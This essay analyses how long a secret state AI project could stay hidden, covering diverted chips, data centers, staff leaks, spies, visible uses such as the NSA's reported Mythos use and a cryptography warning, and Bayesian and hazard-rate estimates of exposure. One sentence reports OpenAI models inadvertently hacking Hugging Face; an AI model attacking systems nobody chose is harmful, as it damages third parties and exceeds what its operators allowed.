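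Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that the plan is expected to trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The scenario's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. But the plan also slows the spread of better algorithms. Without such limits, a covert project could copy public developers' methods and gain that advantage sooner.

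Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips are diverted in practice. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They used indictments and investigative reporting to estimate how many chips had left legitimate supply chains, and got a median of about 530,000. They then multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each seemed to sell, and got about 700,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company.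 The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that anyone has noticed, which the researchers could only narrow to between 10% and 80%.

The two estimates look inconsistent at first. The 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world total, so that total was around 22 million.

| Estimate | Share of world AI computing power | H100-equivalents, out of 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2040, covert diversion (80% interval) | 0.1% to 1.4% | 22,000 to 310,000 |
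| Epoch AI, smuggling through 2025 (90% interval) | 1.3% to 7.3% | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The lowest figure for smuggling is about the same as the highest figure for covert diversion, partly because smugglers had several years and faced weaker enforcement than AI 2040 assumes. Much of the smuggling would also fail the test of leaving no clear proof, since public allegations alone covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

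The smuggled chips also went to many buyers. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A government could try to gather these chips into one project, but it would have to take them from companies that had paid a high price for them. The smuggling estimate is therefore good evidence that hundreds of thousands of chips can go missing from the records, but much weaker evidence that one secret project could collect them.

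An American project would not need to smuggle chips, because American companies already buy most of them legally. No treaty lets China inspect American data centers, so it would have to rely on satellite images, company accounts and spies.

### What a visible building leaves unknown

Finding a data center and estimating its power doesn't show what its chips are used for. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes can't show who uses it or how much of it they use, because cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret. Epoch's entry for Google Omaha lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. If researchers have to guess which part of Google uses a Google data center, they would have little chance of spotting a classified customer there.

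A state could therefore run a secret project in buildings that everyone already knows about. Iraq hid part of its nuclear program from inspectors in much the same way. American national laboratories have had supercomputers for decades, so a new one at a weapons laboratory would not look unusual. A commercial site would offer even more room. A classified project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 7% of the 1.4 million that Epoch AI projected for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

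Some of the most valuable research needs very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

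A secret project could come up with a new training method in an ordinary office, but it would need a much larger facility to be sure the method worked. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important advances only help at large scale. Researchers have to test such ideas on bigger clusters, which are easier to find.

Physical evidence is most useful for setting an upper limit on the models a government could be training. If a country has only 50,000 H100-equivalents, its government can't be training a model that needs two million, however well it guards its laboratories. A rival could learn a lot this way about Britain or France, but much less about the United States, where private companies own millions of chips and a classified project could be using any of them.

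## Check whether the staff could be hidden and kept silent

Many of the people who work with a data center's chips know what the chips are doing, which satellite pictures don't show. A government that wanted to hide an AI project would have to hire hundreds or thousands of such people without a rival noticing, and then keep them quiet for years.

### What recruiting gives away

Suppose an agency sets out to hire 300 well-known AI researchers from companies and universities. A foreign analyst who follows their careers could look for four signs. The last column shows how each would change if the state took over an existing company along with its staff.

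| Sign | What a rival could infer | If the state takes over a company |
|---|---|---|
| Known researchers leave their jobs and name no new employer | Someone is building a team, and their specialties hint at its goal | Most stay in their jobs, so there is little to notice |
| They stop publishing and giving talks | The new work is secret | Little changes, because companies already hide most of their methods |
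| They and their families move to the same area | Roughly where the project is | Only a core team moves, if anyone does |
| They apply for security clearances | The government is behind the project | Hundreds of people at one company apply at about the same time |

One departure is very weak evidence of a secret project, because AI researchers often change jobs, and some start companies that stay quiet for months. Silence is also weaker evidence than it was in Georgy Flerov's day. An analyst would need to find a few dozen people who had disappeared from public view at about the same time.

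Clearances come last in the table, but researchers may apply for them before leaving their current jobs. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that a standard government background check can take months or even years. Investigators go through an applicant's criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives, so several people outside the project could learn that an AI researcher may be about to do secret work. Still, companies with defense contracts also need cleared staff, so a few applications wouldn't prove a new project existed.

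Rules meant to keep staff quiet can also attract attention. *America's Superintelligence Project*, published by Gladstone AI, cites reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek told some employees to hand in their passports because they knew things that might be state secrets. Local officials reportedly phoned headhunters and told them to stop trying to recruit DeepSeek's staff. From this, an American analyst could conclude that Chinese officials valued DeepSeek's work, but couldn't tell how good its next model would be.

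A takeover would hide the recruiting, but some employees would refuse to work for the government and others would fail the vetting. They would leave knowing the company's latest methods, and some might join competitors or return to China. Gladstone AI warns that a national project would have to decide what to do with such people. The decision is easier for a company with a classified branch, which can keep them in its ordinary business.

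### Who could get a clearance

AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, based on where they took their undergraduate degrees. That includes people who have since become American citizens and people who never left China. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Gladstone AI that "well over 50%" of the lab's researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a project restricted to people who could easily get a clearance would lose a lot of talent.

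Requiring clearances would also make the hiring easier to spot. If an agency wanted 300 of the best 1,000 researchers and half of the 1,000 couldn't get clearances, it would have to hire 60% of the other 500. Companies would notice that many departures.

American agencies normally give full clearances only to citizens. Gladstone AI suggests expanding the Limited Access Authorization program, which helps the national laboratories hire foreign experts. It also wants a faster and more thorough clearance process, because the current one can miss a criminal record in another county and makes little use of public information online.

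Some applicants may have to take a polygraph test, and vetting would continue after hiring. Gladstone AI expects a serious project to ask about relatives abroad and past travel, monitor communications, and inspect personal phones and laptops. It also recommends building new sites far from cities, where spies would find it harder to eavesdrop on offices. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Gladstone AI thinks many of the best would put up with it because they see their work as a calling. Both are probably right about some people, so the agency would get a smaller and more committed staff than its salaries alone would attract.

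### What compartmentalization costs

Compartmentalization probably hurts AI research more than it hurt the construction of uranium plants. Researchers learn from each other's failed experiments, and a team that can't see the failures will repeat them. Nobody has measured how much this slows AI research. If secrecy rules made a project 20% slower, it would lose about two and a half months of progress a year compared with its competitors, and a four-month lead would be gone in 20 months.

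One reply is that AI companies already restrict what their staff can see, so a government would add less of a burden than it seems. A RAND report on protecting AI models describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop the best state espionage organizations. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models, because most of a laboratory's work doesn't require access to the full weights.

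Restricting what staff can learn protects model weights better than it protects methods. Researchers told Gladstone AI that a single algorithmic insight could let a rival train models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. To protect such insights, a project would have to limit which researchers talk to each other, which would cut off the conversations it most needs.

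The existing restrictions also don't seem to work very well. Gladstone AI's team was hearing about unreleased training runs as early as 2020, when its members were independent researchers, and it says leaks are still "extremely common". A government that wanted much better secrecy would therefore have to do much more than companies do now. Gladstone AI proposes software that would make secure work less inconvenient, and thinks prototypes could be ready within a year. If the software worked, the 20% in the example might be far too high.

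### How often someone gives a secret away

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for the chance that insiders expose a secret. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the formula can be applied to any group with something to hide:

*L* = 1 − *e*^(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

*L* is the chance that the secret is out after *t* years, *N* is the number of people who know it, and *p* is the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross explains the formula step by step. The chance that one person stays quiet for a year is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *N* do is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Subtracting this from one gives the chance of at least one leak in a year. Grimes uses that chance as the average number of leaks per year, and the rest of the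 formula converts that average into the chance of at least one leak in *t* years.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. The lowest rate, 4.09 in a million, comes from PRISM, an internet surveillance program at the National Security Agency (NSA) that the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. It is based on 30,000 staff and six years of secrecy. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate. The highest rate, 245 in a million, is about 60 times the PRISM rate and comes from a scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI, where 500 people kept quiet for six years.

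| Staff | PRISM rate, 1 year | PRISM rate, 5 years | FBI rate, 1 year | FBI rate, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 1% | 11% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 10% | 51% | 97% |
| 50,000 | 17% | 60% | 63% | 99% |

An AI project with 5,000 staff would therefore have about a 2% chance of being exposed each year at the PRISM rate, but roughly a 50% chance in the first year at the FBI rate.

The 63% in the bottom row is too low. If 50,000 people each had a 245-in-a-million chance of talking, exposure within a year would be almost certain. The formula can never give more than 63% for one year, because it uses a probability where it needs a rate. The error makes almost no difference for 5,000 staff at the PRISM rate. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed a separate error that affected groups whose size changes, and it didn't change the results for a constant staff.

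The Manhattan Project had a far higher leak rate than PRISM, but most of the Army's cases were loose talk, while Grimes counts only a leak that exposes the whole secret. The project's agents handled about 1,500 leak cases among 130,000 people over roughly two years, or 0.6 cases per 100 people per year. At that rate, which is about 1,400 times the PRISM rate, 5,000 staff would produce about 29 cases a year. A project could have dozens of small leaks a year and still stay hidden.

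### How far to trust the 2%

The model has many critics. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one reader called the values Grimes used "completely unsupportable". The economist Richard Tol pointed out that a statistician had published models with changing probabilities in 1972, in a paper Grimes seemed to have missed.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked at only three secrets, all of which came out and which had little in common. The Tuskegee researchers even published their results in medical journals. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the three people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators but had discovered what others were doing. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly answer that all three still worked inside the institutions involved. The people who might expose an AI project's secret therefore include anyone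 who could come across it at work, such as a contractor who maintains the computers.

A more serious problem is that Grimes counted every NSA employee, though far fewer could have known about PRISM. If only 300 did, the rate per informed person would be 100 times higher. If an AI project with 5,000 staff restricted its secret equally well, only 50 people would know it, and the chance of exposure would still be about 2% a year. If all 5,000 knew, exposure within a year would be more likely than not.

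Grimes accepts that using only exposed secrets may make the rate too high, but thinks the generous staff counts more than make up for this. That seems likely for a project in which many people know what they are building. A 2% yearly chance of public exposure is therefore a reasonable low estimate for a tightly compartmentalized project of 5,000, but too low for one that lets its researchers talk freely. The estimate does not include secrets passed only to foreign governments, as the Los Alamos spies did with the Soviet Union.

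### Careless talk

Most leaks will probably be small and accidental. An engineer might complain to a friend about the new security rules, or explain to a spouse why the family has to move. Hagen points out that a secret passed on like this may go no further, or may become just another rumor. A newspaper would usually need more than a rumor, but a foreign intelligence service could combine it with reports of a suspicious building and a list of missing researchers.

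Criminal penalties would help only a little, because they can't deter someone who doesn't realize that a remark is revealing. They might even do harm by leading staff to hide their mistakes from security officers. A modern project would probably do best with regular training and, as in the Manhattan Project, mild punishments for honest mistakes.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers speak out because they think something is wrong. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according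 to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

People can give warnings like these without revealing technical secrets, but a rival still learns something when a researcher who has worked on the newest models says they are frightening. If Coxon had worked on a secret government project, the same announcement would also have revealed that the project existed.

Criminal penalties would probably reduce whistleblowing more than they would reduce careless talk or spying. Researchers can now resign in public and find another job. If speaking out could send them to prison, most would resign quietly or stay. But a few would still speak out, as Snowden did despite enormous personal risks. They would also have more reason to take documents, because the public could not otherwise check their claims.

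A good internal complaints process might do more to prevent leaks. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic scandal, first wrote hundreds of letters to superiors, who ignored them. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, went to the press after managers failed to take his concerns seriously. Better managers might have kept both secrets for longer, but only by fixing or ending what the two men objected to. Managers of a secret AI project would find this difficult if the whistleblower objected to the project itself.

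### Spies

A spy tells one government and tries to keep everyone else from finding out. The best-known suspected case at an AI company in 2026 was at OpenAI, though it may not have involved a spy. On September 30, the company found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI says that a camera installed afterward filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on October 9.

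OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty to intercepting private conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison, and his trial begins on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. They say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026)). The judge who ordered his release on a $1 million bond said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). Whatever the jury decides, executives' conversations about unreleased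 models are an obvious target, and security officers who watched only staff with ties to China would have overlooked him.

Gladstone AI makes a much broader claim about China, that its government has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. It goes on to say that the United States should assume China knows all of their algorithmic secrets. Its team interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers and laboratory staff, but nearly all of the evidence it gives from them is anonymous:

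- A former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence judged that the laboratories were severely penetrated.
- A former senior intelligence official said that unpublished Google research had reached university students in China.
- A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone take the company's most valuable weights. Managers reportedly left them open for months.
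- A researcher at a leading laboratory, which the study does not name, described a running joke there that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because all of its work was probably being spied on.

Some public evidence supports the claim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* reports that a federal grand jury charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. Chinese hackers have also tried to get into OpenAI employees' accounts by sending them deceptive emails.

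Together, this evidence makes it very likely that China has tried to spy on all the leading laboratories and has succeeded at some of them. It doesn't show that China has every laboratory's methods, because a security flaw only makes theft possible and a joke among researchers only shows what they suspect. Gladstone AI also admits that it has no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets. Still, a government project that took over one of the leading laboratories should assume that a spy might already work there.

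Penalties do little against this kind of risk. They may deter someone who would spy for money, but Gladstone AI's sources say that China often pressures people through relatives there, starting with the relatives' health care or careers and sometimes going as far as imprisoning them. An American prison sentence may seem less frightening than that. The recruiting officers are often abroad, beyond the reach of American courts. The Soviet Union could punish its scientists far more severely, yet a director of its secret germ-weapons program still defected.

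A higher chance of getting caught would probably deter more spies than longer prison sentences. After Snowden, the NSA began requiring two people to approve risky tasks and sensitive decisions about data, and watching its staff for unusual behavior. Such rules make it harder to copy a model's weights, which fill very large files. They do much less to stop a researcher who hears a ten-minute explanation of a new training method and repeats it from memory.

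## Check whether the system could be used without revealing it

Even if a project hides its money, buildings and staff, its government gains little until someone uses the system, and using it leaves evidence that outsiders can examine. Delaying use shrinks the system's advantage, because public models keep improving and will eventually match it.

American officials faced a version of this choice in June 2026. They had failed to persuade Anthropic to delay its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so they restricted the models' export. An official told Axios that the technology had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The government wanted to protect itself before others could use the technology to attack it.

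### Which uses give the most away

The table starts with the use that reveals least. The order is a judgment, and a careless operator could easily change it.

| Use | Who could notice | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the project's own research | Hardly anyone outside the project | Nothing directly |
| Analyzing intelligence | A rival whose plans keep failing | That someone understands its secrets unusually well |
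| Fixing the government's own software | Software makers and people who study their updates | Where the flaws were, and how fast someone is finding them |
| Covert cyber operations | The victim and any investigators it hires | Which flaws and tools the attacker used |
| Open military action | The enemy and everyone watching the war | That one side plans or reacts faster than expected |
| Economic or scientific output | Everyone | How good the results are, since experts can check them |

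A project can use its system for its own research for years without showing anyone the results. This use could also build the largest lead, but the lead helps the government only when the government uses the system for something other than that research.

Intelligence analysis becomes visible when officials act on it, so British commanders invented cover stories for what they learned from Enigma messages. The analysis itself leaves no evidence for an enemy to find, but people can still talk about it. eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* describes reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI to process data, summarize documents and organize logistics before the war with Iran.

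If an agency fixes a flaw in software that only it uses, outsiders may never hear about it. But when the flaw is in a commercial product, the manufacturer has to send every customer an update, and attackers routinely compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

The victim of a covert cyber operation can keep and study whatever the attacker leaves behind. AI systems may also attack targets that nobody chose. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If a secret government model had done this, Hugging Face could have investigated the intrusion, and the government could not have explained it without revealing the model.

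An enemy could mistake an AI's battlefield planning for the work of good generals, but might also capture a drone and study its software. Scientific results are harder to disguise. A government could credit one drug or proof to an ordinary laboratory, but after 20 such results, other scientists would want to know how the laboratory did it.

### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos shows how information about such work gets out, though Anthropic had already announced Mythos itself.

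On April 19, Axios, citing two sources, reported that the NSA was using Mythos. This was awkward for the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA and was still in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had named only 12 of the organizations with access, and the NSA was not one of them. It was unclear what the agency was using the model for.

In early June, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) described further reports that Anthropic engineers were helping NSA officials build custom applications for offensive work. Small Wars Journal traced the story to anonymous sources in the Financial Times and noted that nobody had confirmed that Mythos was used in offensive missions.

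On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before their release.

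Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces how social media users turned Warner's remark, quoted in The Economist, into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, replied that it would be a mistake to read the quote literally and regretted leaving out caveats. Some news sites also changed the story. Warner had spoken of "our classified systems", but Security Affairs ran the headline *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*.

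Officials then corrected Warner anonymously. One told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. On June 23 an official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA declined to comment, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The correction is more plausible than Warner's version, but officials had an interest in making their networks sound safer.

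The export restrictions had cut off some of the NSA's staff. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts had been told they would lose the model. The official who spoke to Joshi said the red teams had also lost access, because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. Earlier versions may have remained available to the agency. Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reported that by June 27 the government had let Anthropic restore access for select organizations.

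| What came out | What a rival could learn | What was distorted or missing |
|---|---|---|
| April: the NSA has Mythos | Which agency to watch | What the agency used it for |
| Early June: Anthropic engineers are helping with offensive work | The NSA may attack networks with Mythos | Whether any operation had begun |
| June 11: Warner's remark | The government had tried Mythos on classified systems | Finding flaws became breaking in, if the officials are right |
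| Mid-June: headlines and social media posts | Almost nothing new | An authorized test became a breach |
| June 23: the official correction | The test was real, and it found flaws within hours | How many flaws, and how serious they were |
| Late June: lost access | Some NSA teams depended on a company's program | Which other models they could still use |

The correction probably helped foreign intelligence services more than Warner's remark did. They might have dismissed a senator's secondhand claim as an exaggeration, but an official then confirmed the test and described the result more precisely. If the model had been secret, officials would have had to choose between leaving a wild claim unanswered and confirming part of it.

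If Mythos had been a secret government model, the April report would have revealed its existence, and two months later Warner would have given a rough idea of how capable it was. Neither disclosure involved a spy. But the comparison probably makes secrecy look harder than it is. People speak more freely about a model a company has already announced, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave some of them a reason to talk. Warner would presumably have been far more careful about a model whose existence was classified.

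The lost access is also weak evidence that the NSA had no better model of its own. Its red teams would have had less need for Mythos if they could use something stronger. But the NSA might have had a stronger model that its red teams weren't cleared to use.

### What a warning gives away

Defensive use creates a different problem, because a government may have to warn people about a weakness before they can fix it. The NSA did this on December 2, 2026, when it called for immediately accelerating the move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that should withstand a future quantum computer.

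In a joint statement the same day, NSA officials and two other government cybersecurity offices revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Sabin (2026) pointed out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that they did not identify the companies or the algorithms.

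The warning was about weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI explained that their researchers had found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, and some readers assumed that the warning was about this. Outside cryptographers had found that the published attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that were already impractical.

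By then outsiders were already trying to work out what the weaknesses were. One clue was that the NSA had issued a warning at all, which Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Another was the NSA's guidance, which told operators of national security systems to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that protect websites, sign software and secure cryptocurrencies.

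*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the list that someone may have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. These curves are common in public-key cryptography. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of them, P-256, was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers, unlike most people, may use "broken" to mean that an attack works faster than it should, even if it is still too slow to be practical.

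Others thought people were reading too much into the warning. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, described the change as a strategic priority rather than an emergency. On December 3, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement two days later confirmed real weaknesses, but not that anyone could use them to read private messages. The NSA might also have been repeating an old rule. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), national security systems were already not supposed to use any of the methods on the list.

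Now suppose that only the government had found the weaknesses. A rival would learn from a similar warning that some widely used cryptography was vulnerable. The list of methods to remove would suggest where to look, and the deadline would suggest how close the attack was to being practical. That would be enough for the rival's mathematicians to start working on the right problem.

The warning would not necessarily reveal that AI had found the weakness. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, so a rival could reasonably assume that they had found it. The government could also cite the threat from quantum computers as the reason for the warning. In June, Trump had already set deadlines between 2030 and 2035 for agencies to replace vulnerable cryptography, and he could have brought those deadlines forward without mentioning AI.

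But the cover story would have to fit the advice. The NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break those too, so the advice makes more sense if the danger comes from ordinary computers. A government hiding the real reason might have to omit useful advice like this, leaving some systems vulnerable for longer.

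The government could also say nothing and use the weakness to read other countries' messages. Decrypting copies of intercepted messages leaves no trace on the sender's or recipient's computers, so this might be the safest offensive use. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI say have always existed. Only people with access to classified information could answer. Staying silent would leave American banks and hospitals exposed to anyone else who found the same weaknesses.

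Someone else would probably find the weaknesses too. Two companies found weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other, so a government that got there first might have been the only one to know for just a short time. It could try to gain more time by restricting the companies' research. On December 7, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) carried a Reuters report that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) adds that these could include requiring security clearances for researchers and giving the agency a "first look" at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work.

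With restrictions like these, a government could make a company's discovery a state secret without owning the company or training a model itself. But the restrictions would not bind researchers in China, and the pause became public within days. A rival could infer from the pause, as Flerov did from the missing physics papers, that American officials expected the research to produce something valuable.

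### How much one success should worry a rival

Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 5% chance that the United States has a secret AI system that hacks far better than any public model. Then someone breaks into a well-guarded Chinese network, and investigators cannot explain how. The analysts can use Bayes' rule to work out how far this should change their minds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the system exists ÷ chance of the event if it doesn't)

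Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unexplained break-in has a 60% chance of happening in a given year if the system exists and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A break-in is three times as likely if the system exists, so seeing one triples the odds that it does. The analysts started with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. After one break-in, the odds are 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. The analysts should take the possibility more seriously but still think the system probably doesn't exist.

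If the same thing happens in each of the next two years, the odds triple twice more, reaching 27 to 19, or a probability of 59%. The table shows how much this probability depends on the ratio between the two chances.

| How many times likelier a success is if the system exists | Belief after one success | Belief after three |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 15% |
| 3 | 14% | 59% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |

The American agency can do the same calculation. If it thinks China will start a crash program once China's belief that the system exists passes 50%, it can have two unexplained successes when the ratio is 3, or seven if good cover stories lower the ratio to 1.5. A year without an unexplained break-in lowers China's belief. Such a year has a 40% chance if the system exists and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so it cuts the odds in half. Starting from 5%, belief would fall to about 2.6%.

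The 59% estimate also depends on the break-ins having separate causes. If a spy had stolen passwords for the first one, the same spy could help with the next two. Suppose, after one break-in, the chance of another is 60% with the secret system and 50% without it. The second and third successes would each raise the odds by only a fifth, and the analysts' estimate would be 19%. They should check whether the same person or flaw could explain all three cases before counting them separately.

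### People, spies and public models

A rival can plausibly attribute an unexplained success to something other than AI. Skilled people were breaking into guarded networks long before AI could help them, and a bribed employee can defeat excellent defenses.

Public AI models now provide another explanation. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders asked the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. They were arguing for access to Mythos, so they had some reason to play down how unusual it was. But OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* also predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months as models around the world improved.

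If so, unexplained break-ins will become more common whether or not any government has a secret system. Suppose the yearly chance of one without such a system rises from 20% to 50%. A break-in is then only 1.2 times as likely if the system exists. Three separate break-ins would raise the analysts' belief that it exists from 5% to only about 8%, though the same events would have worried them a few years earlier.

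A government can use this cover only for things that people or public models could plausibly have done. If its system broke into every important network in China in the same week, spies and commercial AI would no longer be believable explanations. A small lead over public models is therefore much easier to use secretly than a large one. An agency with a large lead could limit its system to what a good human team could do, but it would give up much of the advantage it was trying to protect.

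A rival can also respond without identifying the cause. After an unexplained break-in, it will probably replace its passwords, repair its software and search for spies. The American agency could lose access to the network even if nobody in Beijing suspected a secret AI system.

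## Combine the signals into an estimate of how long the secret lasts

A foreign government that fails to notice a project's budget may still find its data center, recruit one of its engineers or recognize its work in a hacked network. Each may be unlikely in a given month, but the chance that at least one happens grows as the months pass.

### Adding the rates

To combine the signals, give each one a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it exposes a secret still intact. A small yearly chance is almost the same number as a rate, so a 2% chance of exposure in a year is a rate of 0.02. Larger chances need converting, because a chance can't exceed 100% but a rate has no upper limit:

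rate = −ln(1 − chance of exposure in one year)

A 50% chance is a rate of 0.69, and a 95% chance is a rate of 3.0.

If the signals are independent, meaning that exposure through one has nothing to do with exposure through another, the rates simply add:

chance that the secret survives *t* years = *e*^(−(sum of rates) × *t*)

The median survival time, by which the secret has had an even chance of coming out, is 0.69 divided by the sum.

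Suppose a project has rates of 0.3 for its money, 0.6 for its data centers, 0.4 for its staff and 0.2 for the use of its system, which add up to 1.5. If the project hid everything ten times better, the sum would be 0.15.

| Sum of rates | Survives one year | Survives five years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | Under 0.1% | 5.5 months |
| 0.15 | 86% | 47% | 4.6 years |

Removing one signal often prolongs the secret less than people expect. For the project with a sum of 1.5, the median would rise only from 5.5 months to 7.6 if the staff never talked.

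The rates may also change over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) gives a general formula for this, which in practice means multiplying each period's rate by its length and adding the results. A project with a rate of 0.1 during a year of planning and 1.5 during a year of construction has a total of 1.6, and a 20% chance of staying secret through both years.

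The same trade-off applies to staff and time. At the lowest leak rate in Grimes's 2016 paper, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, but only about 1,250 could keep it for ten years at the same risk.

### When one discovery leads to another

Real signals are not independent, and this can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic.

One engineer could reveal both where a data center is and who works there. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest using whistleblower programs and other incentives to expose hidden data centers, so an analyst might easily count the same whistleblower under both staff and buildings, which would make the sum too high.

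Some clues also reveal a secret only in combination. Suppose a rival will recognize the project only after finding both its building and its missing researchers, and finds each independently at a rate of 0.5 a year. The chance that it has found both after *t* years is (1 − *e*^(−0.5*t*))², which is 15% after one year and 40% after two. An analyst who gave each clue a rate of zero because neither proves anything by itself would wrongly estimate that the rival had no chance of discovering the project.

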